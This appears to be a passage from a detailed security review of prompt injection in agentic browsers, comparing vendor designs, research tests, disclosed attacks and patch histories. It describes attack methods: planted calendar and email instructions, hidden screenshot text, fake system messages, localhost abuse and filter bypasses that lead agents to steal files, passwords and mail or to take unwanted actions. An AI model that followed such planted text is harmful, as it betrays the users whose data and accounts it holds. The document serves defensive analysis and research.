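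So OpenAI promises that attacks will become harder and more expensive, until people can trust an agent with their browser as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". It does not promise that attacks will stop. Meanwhile, it advised Atlas users to stay logged out when a task didn't need an account, to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to deal with all their email.

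The comparison with scams is useful, since people keep using email and online banking even though some of them get cheated. But text that manipulates a model may work against a large share of its users, whereas a lie that fools one bank customer may not fool the next. A vendor can, however, fix the model for everyone at once, which nobody can do for human gullibility. Whether the loop reduces total harm therefore depends on how long an attack keeps working before the fix, and the December post gives no figure for that.

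Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wanted much clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Eriksen was objecting to relying on repair, which is compatible with the view that design decides the risk. OpenAI put more weight on limits three months later, when it published the customer-service comparison.

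Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported the weaknesses they found to every vendor they had tested. Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful responses, according to the two researchers, but OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete injection attack. That suggests OpenAI still gave priority to attacks that succeed in deceiving the model. A vendor that expects some deceptions to succeed has good reason to repair the security boundary behind the model before anyone deceives it.

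### Separate fixes or one shared rule

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each drawn their own boundaries, and each asks users to trust that it will maintain them. Trail of Bits instead recommends one rule to all developers of agentic browsers, an extended same-origin policy. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the conversation, and the list would determine which requests the agent could make:

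1. If the list is empty, the agent can make requests freely.
2. If it contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin.
3. If it contains several, the agent can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Attached files also count as origins. The agent could use web search only while the list was empty, because a search returns text from many sites at once.

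A major advantage of the rule is that it requires no judgement about relevance. It would have stopped the cross-site theft that the firm demonstrated, but it would also prevent much ordinary use. An agent comparing flights could read the first airline's site but could not then open the second. If the user supplied both pages, the agent could compare them but not make the booking. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible when well designed and says it needs further research, which is certainly true of this simple form. The rule also would not stop an attack that stays within one site, such as the firm's Instagram example.

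Chrome's design permits the flight comparison because a model can classify both airlines as relevant. A shared rule would have to allow such tasks without relying so heavily on a model's classification. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest research directions including a separate agent for each origin, reliable records of where each piece of information came from, and secure controls that only a human can operate for certain sensitive actions. They also call for standardisation across agentic browsers. The seven products they examined differed on almost every capability, which suggests that the industry had not settled how agents should fit into browser security. For now, they recommend that users avoid agentic browsers.

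Kohlbrenner is less absolute about the future. He told the University of Washington's news service, "They may get there in time, but they're not there yet." The disagreement with vendors is therefore mostly about who should set the limits and when the products are ready for the public.

The best argument for a shared rule is that a vendor can loosen its own limits whenever it likes. Anthropic replaced its block on financial sites with a request for permission. In July 2026 Google let Gemini Spark, another of its agents, use people's signed-in accounts and saved credentials in Chrome with their permission (Sood, 2026, *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome*). Better defences may justify both changes, and Google still requires approval for sensitive actions. But Roesner told the university that companies were releasing these browsers under competitive pressure, and such pressure gives a company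 an incentive to remove whatever annoys its customers. A shared rule would at least keep a cautious vendor from losing customers over its limits.

The main argument for separate fixes is speed. Chrome can update itself quickly, and Google did not need its competitors' consent to introduce origin lists. A standard adopted too early might also set the wrong boundary, since nobody has yet shown which cross-origin flows users want. The history of SQL injection suggests that waiting can do harm. By David C's account, websites went through a decade of break-ins and leaks before better defaults and practices made the attack rare.

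### Whether the safest products simply do less

One objection is that vendors have achieved safety mainly by removing the agent. Firefox's assistant was the least risky of the seven products in the University of Washington study, but also the most limited. The university says there is currently no clear way to fix the problems the researchers found while keeping the browsers' capabilities. Lockdown Mode may be stronger evidence, because OpenAI could offer its strictest protection only by switching off Agent Mode.

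The objection is correct for those products but not in general, because products that can do the same work don't all carry about the same risk. In the Washington tests, Claude's extension and Atlas in its agent mode read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Chrome and Comet did not, although they could also type into pages. An agent rarely needs to read a password to be useful. Claude's extension could also run its own scripts inside pages, including in frames from other origins, which none of the other products did. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded what the agents did but could not always tell whether code or training had prevented other actions, so some of these differences may be less firm than they look.

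Some designs let an agent do more while exposing less. Google's password manager can sign the agent in to a site without giving the model the password, and Anthropic offers a similar arrangement with 1Password. A shopper loses nothing if the model never sees irrelevant advertisements. The origin checks that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS slowed it by only 2% to 6%.

The objection is much harder to answer for tasks in which a stranger's text has to influence what the agent does with an account. Most vendors handle at least some of these tasks by asking the user for approval, but users make mistakes too. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on warnings, and in which repeated permission requests tired them into less secure behaviour. Anthropic's automatic mode avoids most of these requests by letting a classifier decide, but the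 classifier can also be wrong. By the reasoning behind the refund cap, either arrangement is tolerable only if something else limits the loss from a mistaken approval. A ban on purchases does this for money, but an equivalent for a private email is hard to think of because the harm is complete once the agent has sent it.

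## Tests of several browsers side by side

Comparing products tests both views. If the risk comes with the category, browsers built by separate companies should share the same weakness. If it depends on design, browsers with tighter limits should do better. In 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what the agents in seven products could see and do, and Zenity attacked five.

Both predictions could be true, because they concern different parts of an attack. Strangers might be able to deceive the model in every product, while the deceived agent can reach far more in some products than in others. The products are also not fully independent. Six of the seven in the Washington study run on Chromium, and a few companies supply most of the models, so a shared weakness could come from common habits.

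### How the Washington study worked

Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each product on a Mac. They tested Atlas with its Agent Mode on and off, which gives eight sets of results for seven products. They left out Safari, which could only summarise pages, and tools such as Amazon's Nova Act, which mainly automate a browser rather than work alongside a person using it.

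They tested whether an agent asked about a page receives embedded frames, other tabs, text the user would have to scroll to, or content that a site shows only to a particular visitor. They also checked whether the agent could read what the user had typed, fill in a form, obey an instruction on the page or run its own scripts. The remaining questions were about memory, such as whether an agent on one site would use what it had learned on another.

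Agents don't always describe their own abilities correctly, so the researchers built test pages about a fictional Alice, who liked a different animal on almost every page. The main page mentioned cats, and a frame inside it mentioned horses, so an agent that reported both had read the frame. Text further down the page and text that depended on a cookie each mentioned a different animal.

The researchers recorded a "yes" if an agent did something even once. When it didn't, they tried at least three more times in new conversations. A "yes" is therefore solid, but a "no" is weaker evidence because three attempts have about a 50% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs one time in five.

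| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Reads masked passwords | Acts on pages | Runs its own scripts | Uses past chats in other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| Atlas, Agent Mode off | No | Only through chat memory | No | Asks to switch to Agent Mode | No | Yes |
| Atlas, Agent Mode on | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | No | Yes |
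| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, with auto browse | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except in password fields | No | Yes |

The table does not show that all seven products gave the model the page as the user saw it, including personalised content (Atlas in Agent Mode did so once the user had chosen its logged-in setting). Every product could therefore expose a model to both private data and strangers' text, two of Willison's three ingredients for data theft. The products differed mainly in whether the agent could send the data out.

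### Similar models with different powers

The most useful comparisons are between products that use roughly the same model. Firefox's AI Mode has no model of its own, so the user connects an existing chatbot. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried it with Claude and ChatGPT and found no difference. Claude had none of the powers in the table when used in Firefox, but it had all of them except the use of past chats in Anthropic's own extension. The two products may have used different versions of Claude, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

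Atlas allows the same comparison within one browser. It reported what was in frames and typed into pages only when Agent Mode was on.

Some products combine strict and loose limits in ways that look almost accidental. Edge's Copilot was so strict about frames that it denied the test page had any, yet it was the only agent that read tabs from other origins without asking. Comet read other tabs only if they came from the same origin, much as the same-origin policy would require, but it ignored origin when reading frames. If the nature of agents determined these limits, the products would probably be more alike.

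The same table also gives some support to the category argument. The four agents that could act on pages (Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet) all read frames from other origins. On this reading, the other products were safer only because their agents couldn't act on pages.

The four vendors also seem to have introduced this weakness in different ways. Atlas and Claude missed text in a cross-origin frame if the user would have had to scroll to it, so they probably processed the frame only as part of a screenshot. Gemini and Comet read that text too, so their software presumably collected the frame's contents directly. This difference suggests that the vendors were responding to the same demand for an agent that sees what the user sees, and had not simply copied a mistake. But Google had already published a design that leaves out irrelevant frames, which suggests that Google, at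 least, thought the weakness could be removed.

### Theft in both directions

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet all had the read and write access needed for cross-origin theft, so an attacker would only have to deceive the model. They carried out the complete theft only on Atlas.

The attack worked in two directions. In one test, a hostile page read the contents of a frame from a different origin, and in the other, a hostile frame read the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because pages full of private data embed frames from other companies, especially advertisements. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's mail. The first attack is less worrying because a frame seldom contains much worth stealing. Sites with secrets often refuse to appear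 inside another site's page, and browsers restrict the cookies that frames can use.

In Atlas, the same-origin policy no longer stopped such an advertisement, and the data was only as safe as the model's resistance to injection.

The same powers would let a hostile site act on another site, for instance by having the agent submit a form there. The researchers tested part of this on Claude for Chrome. Claude followed instructions in a frame and ran a script that changed the surrounding page, which belonged to a different origin. The user had to confirm the action first, so the test shows that Claude could change a page from another origin, but not that an attacker could make it do so without the user's confirmation.

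Shared memory is a danger even without an injection or an agent that can act. Suppose a user visits a fake bank site that lists a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the fraud but store the number without its source. If the user later asks for the bank's number, the agent could supply the false one. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all carried information from past chats into other tabs. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven of Alice's animals from pages the researchers had visited earlier. When asked to combine information from two named tabs, Atlas sometimes mixed in details from other pages.

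Although Claude had the most power over pages, it avoided this problem because it did not share past chats across tabs. A single ranking of the products would hide that difference.

### How far the results can be trusted

In their basic test, Roesner and Kohlbrenner put instructions on a page and asked the agent to do what the page said. This is much easier for an attacker than a real case because the user has invited the agent to obey. Atlas in Agent Mode followed the instructions, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to develop sophisticated injections, so for those three, the conclusion that a hostile page could steal data assumes that somebody could write a better one. That was reasonable, given how often others had reported such attacks, but the study does not measure how hard writing one would be.

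The tests could not always show whether a limit came from a browser's code or from its model's training. With Agent Mode off, Atlas sometimes included frames in its summaries during early trials but consistently left them out in the final ones, so the researchers suspect that the model was declining to use them. If they are right, an injection that deceives the agent may also remove that restriction.

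The products changed during the tests. Gemini could not type into pages in the early experiments, but it could by the end because Google had released auto browse. The results also depended on settings. The researchers let Claude follow its own plans without asking for approval each time, so their results show how it behaves with little supervision.

Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and Microsoft's browser did fairly well. But the tests are simple and the researchers published the pages they used, so anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test on a current version of the browser.

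### What the vendors said about the Washington findings

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. According to their paper, Google, Microsoft and Brave replied, OpenAI declined, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not answered. Later accounts differ. The Roesner and Kohlbrenner project page, last updated on April 15, lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that never replied, and omits Perplexity. The University of Washington reports that Perplexity and OpenAI declined while Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

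The most likely explanation is that Perplexity declined after the researchers had finished the paper, and that the project page has "Firefox" in one place where it should have "Perplexity". If so, of the four vendors whose products were exposed to cross-origin theft, only Google discussed the findings with the researchers.

The project page also warns particularly against Claude for Chrome, because the extension can run scripts inside pages, and counts Atlas, Comet and Gemini among the riskier browsers too. It describes Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Its general advice is to "proceed with caution", which is milder than the paper's recommendation to avoid agentic browsers.

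### Zenity's attacks on five products

Zenity presented working injection attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The Washington study had mostly assumed such injections rather than demonstrated them. Each of Zenity's attacks began with content an agent might ordinarily encounter, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a social media comment.

| Product | What the deceived agent did | Vendor response that Zenity reports |
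|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Leaked the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive with the attacker, and helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic closed the report without announcing a fix |
| Comet | Sent out local files, helped take over a 1Password account, and gave the attacker control of the computer | Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files |
| Atlas | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, arranged an Amazon order on their card, and opened a private GitHub repository to the attacker | OpenAI acknowledged the risk but issued no patch |
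| Gemini in Chrome | Gave the attacker control of the computer and deleted live servers from the user's cloud account | No individual response given |
| Copilot in Edge | Corrupted a database and leaked the user's browsing history | No individual response given |

The attacks that went beyond web accounts often used localhost, the address a computer uses to contact itself. Programmers run tools there that may accept any request from the same machine. Comet opened localhost pages freely. Gemini and Edge tried to block them, but Zenity says it quickly got past both blocks. The damage depended on what the victim was running. The Comet attack used an interface for local AI models, the Gemini attack used a programming notebook, and the Edge attack used a database manager. Most people run none of these, so the attacks on the computer itself mainly threaten developers.

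Zenity describes the attacks as needing "zero human intervention", which is slightly too strong because the user still has to give the agent an ordinary task. One technique plants false entries in the browser's history so that the agent will later treat them as real. It also needs a click by the user or the agent. The attacker used it against Gemini's cloud servers, Edge's browsing history and Atlas's access to GitHub.

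The attack on Claude worked even when the user had told it to ask before acting. The theft from Google Drive required the user to approve a plan, but approval failed as a defence because the plan looked reasonable.

### The defence that held on Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the company's researchers had tested. Atlas did not let its agent reach localhost or local files. It also checked pages for suspicious content and injections, assessed whether the user wanted to act on a sensitive site, and told the model to ask before sending a message.

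The researchers got past every check that relied on a model's judgement or on instructions to a model. They could not get past a limit in the browser's code on clicking Amazon's final purchase button, despite trying for a couple of days. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so, apparently treating the agent as the customer.

OpenAI's limit worked as written, but it applied to a button and not to every way of making a purchase. OpenAI could also have stopped its agent from talking to Rufus, though it can hardly anticipate every assistant that shops might add. Amazon could have covered both routes by requiring the customer to confirm an order to a new address. Because the browser's maker and the website each control some of the limits on the agent, this case favours a shared rule over separate fixes.

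The ban on localhost and local files may have mattered more than the purchase limit. Zenity Labs describes no attack in which someone took control of the victim's computer through Atlas. The known damage was serious but stayed within web accounts, whereas Comet and Gemini let the attacker go further. One would expect such a difference if limits in code determine how much damage a successful deception can do.

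Bargury had summarised the products in similar terms in an abstract before the talk, writing that Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, Gemini and Edge expose localhost, Comet opens the file system, and Claude runs scripts on any site. This summary oversimplifies the evidence. The Washington study found that Gemini, Claude and Comet could also carry data across origins, and Google and Microsoft had at least tried to block localhost in Gemini and Edge. Still, the list is a fair guide to how the powers vendors gave their agents differed.

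### Fixes, refusals and missing answers

After an earlier disclosure, Perplexity made the clearest repair by adding a code-level block on the Comet agent's access to local files. Zenity later found two ways around the block.

Anthropic treated the findings differently. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the researchers reported the injection on December 27, 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. A month later the report was closed as "informative", a label that usually means no immediate fix is needed. HackerOne closed a second report, on account takeover, as a duplicate, and Anthropic said that report was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme. The researchers wrote that the risks remained at publication.

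OpenAI received the Atlas findings on January 11. On February 17, it acknowledged "meaningful risks" and said it was actively working on resistance to injection. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the Claude and Atlas weaknesses were both still unpatched. OpenAI retired Atlas within days of the conference, and the attacks do not show whether its replacements have the same weaknesses.

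CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* does not say which of the five vendors called the behaviour intended. Of the responses on record, Anthropic's decision comes closest, but a company can rule a report ineligible for its disclosure programme without regarding the behaviour as desirable. Google's and Microsoft's positions are unclear.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. Zenity Labs says the Atlas attacks have no patch, but it also recommends strict limits in code, so it seems to mean only that a small correction would not be enough.

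### What recurs and what varies

Tests repeatedly find agentic browsers exposed to injection. Zenity says its attacks reached every major agentic browser it tested. LayerX, another security company, tested six tools in June and got AI browsers including Atlas and Comet to bypass their safeguards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. A September attack called BragJack also affected five products, but it came from a malicious extension, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026).

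These results don't establish that all the models are equally easy to deceive. Zenity chose its own targets and reported successful attacks without giving the number of attempts, so a model much more resistant than its competitors could still appear beside them in the list. In the Washington tests, Claude, Comet and Gemini refused the simple injection that Atlas followed.

A deceived agent's reach varies widely between products and over time. In the Washington tests, Edge's Copilot could not type into a page, and in April the researchers still listed Edge among the more secure products. By August, Zenity had made Copilot in Edge corrupt a database. Either Microsoft had given the agent more power or the two teams had tested different features. Either way, the danger came from the agent's ability to act, and a verdict on Edge means little unless it specifies the date and mode tested.

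The comparisons therefore suggest that vendors had not yet eliminated deception through training, and that the risk varies between agentic browsers. They provide less evidence on whether a vendor can offer a fully capable agent without the risk of cross-origin theft. Every product in the Washington study that could act on pages could also read across origins, so the study included no commercial agent that did useful work in the user's accounts while ordinary code controlled where the data could go.

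## Whether patches have held

Test results go out of date as vendors repair their products, so the repairs are also evidence. Their importance depends on how much of the problem each one removes. Suppose planted text leads an agent to send a user's files to a stranger. The vendor could train the model to recognise that text, which closes one route to the files. It could stop the agent from opening local files at all, which closes a whole class of routes but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Or it could make the model ignore all planted instructions, which would remove the underlying weakness. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all acknowledged that they can't yet do that.

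Perplexity's Comet has the most detailed public record of repairs. Three outside teams attacked it in 2025, and two of them published dated accounts of how the company responded.

### The audit before Comet's launch

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet's assistant before releasing the browser. The firm ran its tests in April 2025 but did not publish its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), until ten months later.

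The auditors first mapped where data could move. The user's computer held cookies, profiles and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching browser history connected the two. An attacker who misdirected those tools might be able to take private data from a signed-in account, so the auditors wrote attacks to test this.

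In all five attacks they built, the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, and the agent sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. Some of the planted text was disguised as directions for summarising the page or as a security check the agent had to pass. Other text imitated messages from Comet's software or from the user.

The model resisted attacks inconsistently. One fake system warning worked only because the auditors had accidentally misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent.

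Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says in the post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits doesn't list the changes but refers readers to Perplexity's publications for them. Among other things, it advises other companies to assign separate levels of trust to the user's words, the system's instructions and outside content, and to give an agent only the powers it needs.

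Brave published its first findings about a month after Comet's public release, according to Tom's Hardware. As in the audit, the user asked for a summary and the agent took something from the user's Gmail, this time a login code. Comet also lacked the separation between page text and the user's words that the auditors recommend. Polley's statement may be accurate about the five attacks in the audit, but the weakness behind them was still there in July.

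### Perplexity's repairs after the launch

The dates below come from the timelines Chaikin and Sahib published for Brave and from two *PerplexedBrowser* posts by Zenity Labs. Day counts start from the date of each report to Perplexity.

| Report to Perplexity | First fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2025 (Brave): a Reddit comment makes Comet give away a login code | July 27 (day 2) | Brave found the fix incomplete on July 28 (day 3). The attack seemed to have stopped working by August 13 (day 19). Brave published on August 20 (day 26), then found that Perplexity had still not fully fixed the problem. |
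| October 1, 2025 (Brave): instructions hidden in screenshots | None in Brave's timeline | Brave published on October 21 (day 20). |
| October 22, 2025 (Zenity): theft of local files | January 23, 2026 (day 93) | Zenity reported a bypass on January 27 (day 97). Perplexity patched again on February 11 (day 112), and Zenity confirmed the fix on February 13 (day 114). Zenity later reported another bypass, without a date. |
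| November 3, 2025 (Zenity): theft from a password manager | February 13, 2026 (day 102) | The strongest new protection was off by default. |

Perplexity acted within two days of Brave's first report, so slowness doesn't explain why that fix failed. Chaikin and Sahib don't describe the fix, but their October finding suggests why this kind of problem is hard to fix. Comet lets users ask about a screenshot of a page. The researchers hid instructions in an image, using text too faint for a person to notice, and Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that cleaned only the text of web pages would have missed them, so every new kind of input may need its own defence.

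### The block on local files

Zenity's October attack began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, planted text in the invitation sent the agent to the attacker's site, which led it to open folders on the user's computer. The agent read a file of passwords and sent the contents out in a web address. In one version, Comet warned the user only after sending the data.

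Part of the planted text imitated the reminders that Comet's software sends to its own model. Trail of Bits had used the same kind of imitation in April, so Perplexity had known about it for six months. Zenity Labs set up attacker and victim Google accounts and revised the invitation until it worked reliably across many ordinary requests. A real attacker could test an invitation privately in the same way and then need only one attempt on the target. Zenity Labs notes that this testing is noisy, which gives the vendor a chance to notice it.

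Perplexity's main repair was a change to Comet's code that did not depend on detecting such text. It blocked the agent from opening addresses on the local disk, whatever instructions the model was following, but users could still open them. Zenity Labs praised the change for treating the agent itself as untrusted.

Four days later, Zenity Labs reported that an address written in a different form still let the agent browse the disk. Perplexity fixed that too. Zenity says its researchers then got past the filter again by adding an ending that made the address look like an ordinary document. It doesn't say whether Perplexity has fixed this second bypass, so the February repair can't be called final.

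The two bypasses support a narrower claim than Zenity's conclusion that there is "almost always another way to the same destination" while an agent follows untrusted instructions. In both cases the rule was sound, but the code that enforced it didn't recognise every address that leads to a local file, a mistake programmers have made in many kinds of software. A check when the browser opens the file, whatever form the address takes, would probably be harder to evade.

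The August attack through localhost, which gave Zenity control of a computer running Comet, better supports the company's broader point. An attacker with that much control could presumably read the user's files without the agent opening one, so even a perfect block on file addresses would not prevent this.

### The password manager

The other report concerned 1Password, a password manager that had announced a partnership with Perplexity in September 2025. If the user had recently unlocked 1Password's browser extension, Comet could open the password vault on the web without signing in again. By default, the extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours.

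Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* post describes how a calendar invitation again misled the agent, which opened the 1Password vault, revealed a stored password and sent it to the attacker. In a second version, the agent changed the account password and sent out the secret key needed to sign in on a new device. A second login factor would have kept the attacker out of the account but would not have protected the entries the agent had already read.

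Perplexity used this attack as a model to improve its detection of injections, and made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. It also let users list sites where the agent cannot operate. Zenity Labs considers the site list the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and says it would have prevented the whole attack. However, users had to find the setting and add each site themselves.

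1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but it still added two options. One turns off automatic sign-in to the vault, and the other makes the extension ask, in a window the agent can't see, before it fills in a password. Both were off by default, and Zenity Labs writes that users are exposed to the risk unless they turn the protections on.

Public summaries made the repair sound more complete than it was. CyberScoop reported that Perplexity had issued a fix in February, and Zenity said in a March 3 press release that Perplexity had addressed "the underlying browser-side agent execution issue". For people who never opened the settings, only the detector and the confirmations had changed. Perplexity and 1Password could have stopped this attack for everyone but left the decision to users, presumably because a stricter default would have made their integration less convenient.

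### Ordinary bugs and late updates

Some flaws in agentic browsers have little to do with how easily models are tricked. Three days after OpenAI launched Atlas, the security company NeuralTrust described one in the browser's address bar. The bar accepted both web addresses and requests to the agent, so Atlas had to tell them apart. *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection* (Jordà, 2025) showed that an attacker could write text that looked like a link but was not a valid address. Atlas then treated the text as a request from the user, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say*.

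This differs from the other injections in the debate because, as Futurism points out, the user had to copy the false link and paste it into the bar. The model also didn't mistake the source of the text, since the browser's code labeled it as the user's input, which in a sense it was. The code could instead reject anything that resembles an address but fails the check, or ask the user what they meant. It is unclear whether OpenAI made such a change before it retired Atlas.

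Comet also had a universal cross-site scripting bug, which researchers at Hacktron found in the built-in extension where most of the browser's assistant runs. Such bugs let an attacker run scripts inside other websites' pages, and they existed long before AI agents.

Anthropic's extension had a similar problem in May 2026, according to the newsletter AI Central. It trusted any script running on the claude.ai site, without checking whether the script came from Anthropic or from another extension. LayerX used this to make Claude share a file from Google Drive, summarise private mail and delete the evidence. Anthropic's patch added permission prompts for sensitive actions, but LayerX got around it within three hours by switching the extension to a mode without those prompts. The bug was an ordinary one, and the patch apparently didn't change which scripts the extension trusted. A quick bypass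 therefore doesn't prove that a flaw is inherent to agents.

Late updates are the most ordinary problem. When Google fixes a security flaw in Chromium, attackers can compare the public code before and after the fix to find the flaw. Every other browser built on Chromium stays exposed until its maker releases the fix. Some of the unnamed browsers in Trail of Bits' January results were weeks or months behind.

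An old vulnerability of this kind can let an attacker break the sandbox or the same-origin policy without deceiving a model. An agent may make the delay in updating somewhat more dangerous, since planted text can send it to a page that exploits the vulnerability. But the remedy is to release updates faster. A vendor that offers only a Chrome extension mostly avoids the problem, because Google updates the browser itself.

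### Which repairs lasted

The repairs fall into three groups: fixes for ordinary bugs, restrictions that remove a whole capability, and filters that try to recognise an attack.

Ordinary bugs should be the easiest to fix for good. Questions such as whether a piece of text is a valid address or who sent a command have definite answers, so a programmer can correct the code and add a test that catches the error if it returns. But there is surprisingly little proof that particular fixes have lasted. Researchers publish new bugs and failed patches, and they have little reason to announce that last year's patch still works. More of these fixes have therefore probably lasted than the public record suggests, and patches in general look less reliable than they are.

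Restrictions have a mixed record. The block on local files was meant to be complete, but Zenity got past it twice. No one has reported a failure of the site list, though Zenity Labs doesn't describe trying to break it. Outsiders can at least test a restriction. If anyone gets the agent to open a local file, the block has failed, and Perplexity knows what to repair.

Filters have done worst. Brave found that the August fix had not removed the kind of attack it was meant to stop. LayerX's June attack, which presented the task as a game, worked on Comet and the five other tools tested. Eight months earlier, Perplexity had received a report of Zenity's attack on local files, which also used a game-like story, and it had since improved its detector. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that most of the vendors had not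 yet fixed the problem. That is weaker evidence than a failed fix, because vendors may still be able to stop an attack they have not tried to stop.

### Whether this is normal maintenance

Vendors can fairly reply that every browser needs constant patching. Chrome keeps different sites in separate processes to strengthen the same-origin policy, yet researchers have bypassed this separation by exploiting missing checks or confusion about which origin a request belonged to. Few people would conclude that the same-origin policy is unworkable. On this view, Comet had a bad first year for security because it is a new browser.

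This argument is persuasive for the block on local files. Comet has a limited number of ways to open a file, and Perplexity's engineers can look for them in the code, so each repair should leave fewer ways around the block. The argument is much less persuasive for the filters, because nobody can list every way to word deceptive text.

An attacker has to find another fault after Google corrects a faulty check in Chrome, but may only have to rewrite the message after a vendor improves a filter. Comet's early record fits the second case. The audit and Brave's first report, three months apart, described attacks with the same trigger and target, and Zenity's attack used a kind of imitation that the auditors had already demonstrated. OpenAI repeatedly finds attacks and retrains its models, trying to make each repair cover many wordings.

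Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, argues that Brave's later findings in other products proved that Perplexity's security problem was not "a one-off case of bad security practices". Those findings show that the weakness is common, but they are weaker evidence on whether good repairs fail. Sahib also reports that OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into Atlas, which suggests that vendors had useful measures they had not yet taken.

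Perplexity may have had such measures too. In several attacks on Comet, the agent sent out the stolen data by opening a web address that contained it. None of the repairs Zenity Labs describes puts a fixed limit on that step, whereas Google's design for Chrome includes one. Comet's history is therefore good evidence that attackers keep getting past filters, but it doesn't show that a better-contained agent would fail the same way. To show that the flaw is unfixable, researchers would need to keep defeating a browser that limits what its agent can read, do and send, without relying on mistakes in the code that enforces those limits.

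## Whether training can make the agent resist

Comet's filters kept failing because attackers could reword their messages, but some models have since become much harder to deceive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, reports that Anthropic made 1,100 injection attempts against the model in a browser test and that none succeeded with its strongest safeguards on. If real attackers did equally badly, the agent's powers would matter much less, because hardly anyone could misuse them. How well the test predicts real attackers' success depends largely on how the testers chose their attacks.

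### How OpenAI trains an attacker

Models learn to resist injections by practising on them. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising and refusing them. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The method needs many good attacks. OpenAI gets some of them from its automated attacker, a second language model also trained by reinforcement learning.

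OpenAI described the process in December 2025:

1. The attacking model drafts an injection meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as send an email or a bank transfer.
2. A simulator runs the agent as if it had come across that text during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model uses the record to revise its draft, and repeats the simulation several times before it commits to a final attack.
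5. Training rewards the attacking model for final attacks that succeed, so its later attacks tend to be better.

The simulator's record matters because a harmful task can take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the reward comes only at the end. If the task isn't completed, the reward alone doesn't show whether the agent ignored the planted text or followed it for fifty steps and then stopped.

In one attack the system found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI retrains the agent on such attacks, giving priority to those that currently work, and had already sent one retrained version to all Atlas users.

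OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks, so an automated search probably misses some that people would find. The agent learns to resist attacks that the automated attacker can produce, but other attackers may use different ones. OpenAI gave no success rates, so its account makes the method plausible but doesn't show how well it works.

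### Anthropic's published rates

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since the first pilot. The rates without safeguards reflect the model's own training. The safeguards have changed over time, and by July 2026 the strongest set was the automatic mode. It combines the classifier that checks each action with probes, Anthropic's name for detectors that scan whatever the agent reads. Both are trained systems, so they are also probabilistic.

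| Published | Model | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Did the attacker adapt? | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not named | 29, in 123 test cases | Not stated | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Not stated | 100 | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 129 | 10 | Anthropic calls the test adaptive | 31.5% | 0.08% |
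| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 129 | 10 | Anthropic calls the test adaptive | 3.70% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, tested again | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 110 | 10 | No, testers reused attacks made against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% | 0% |

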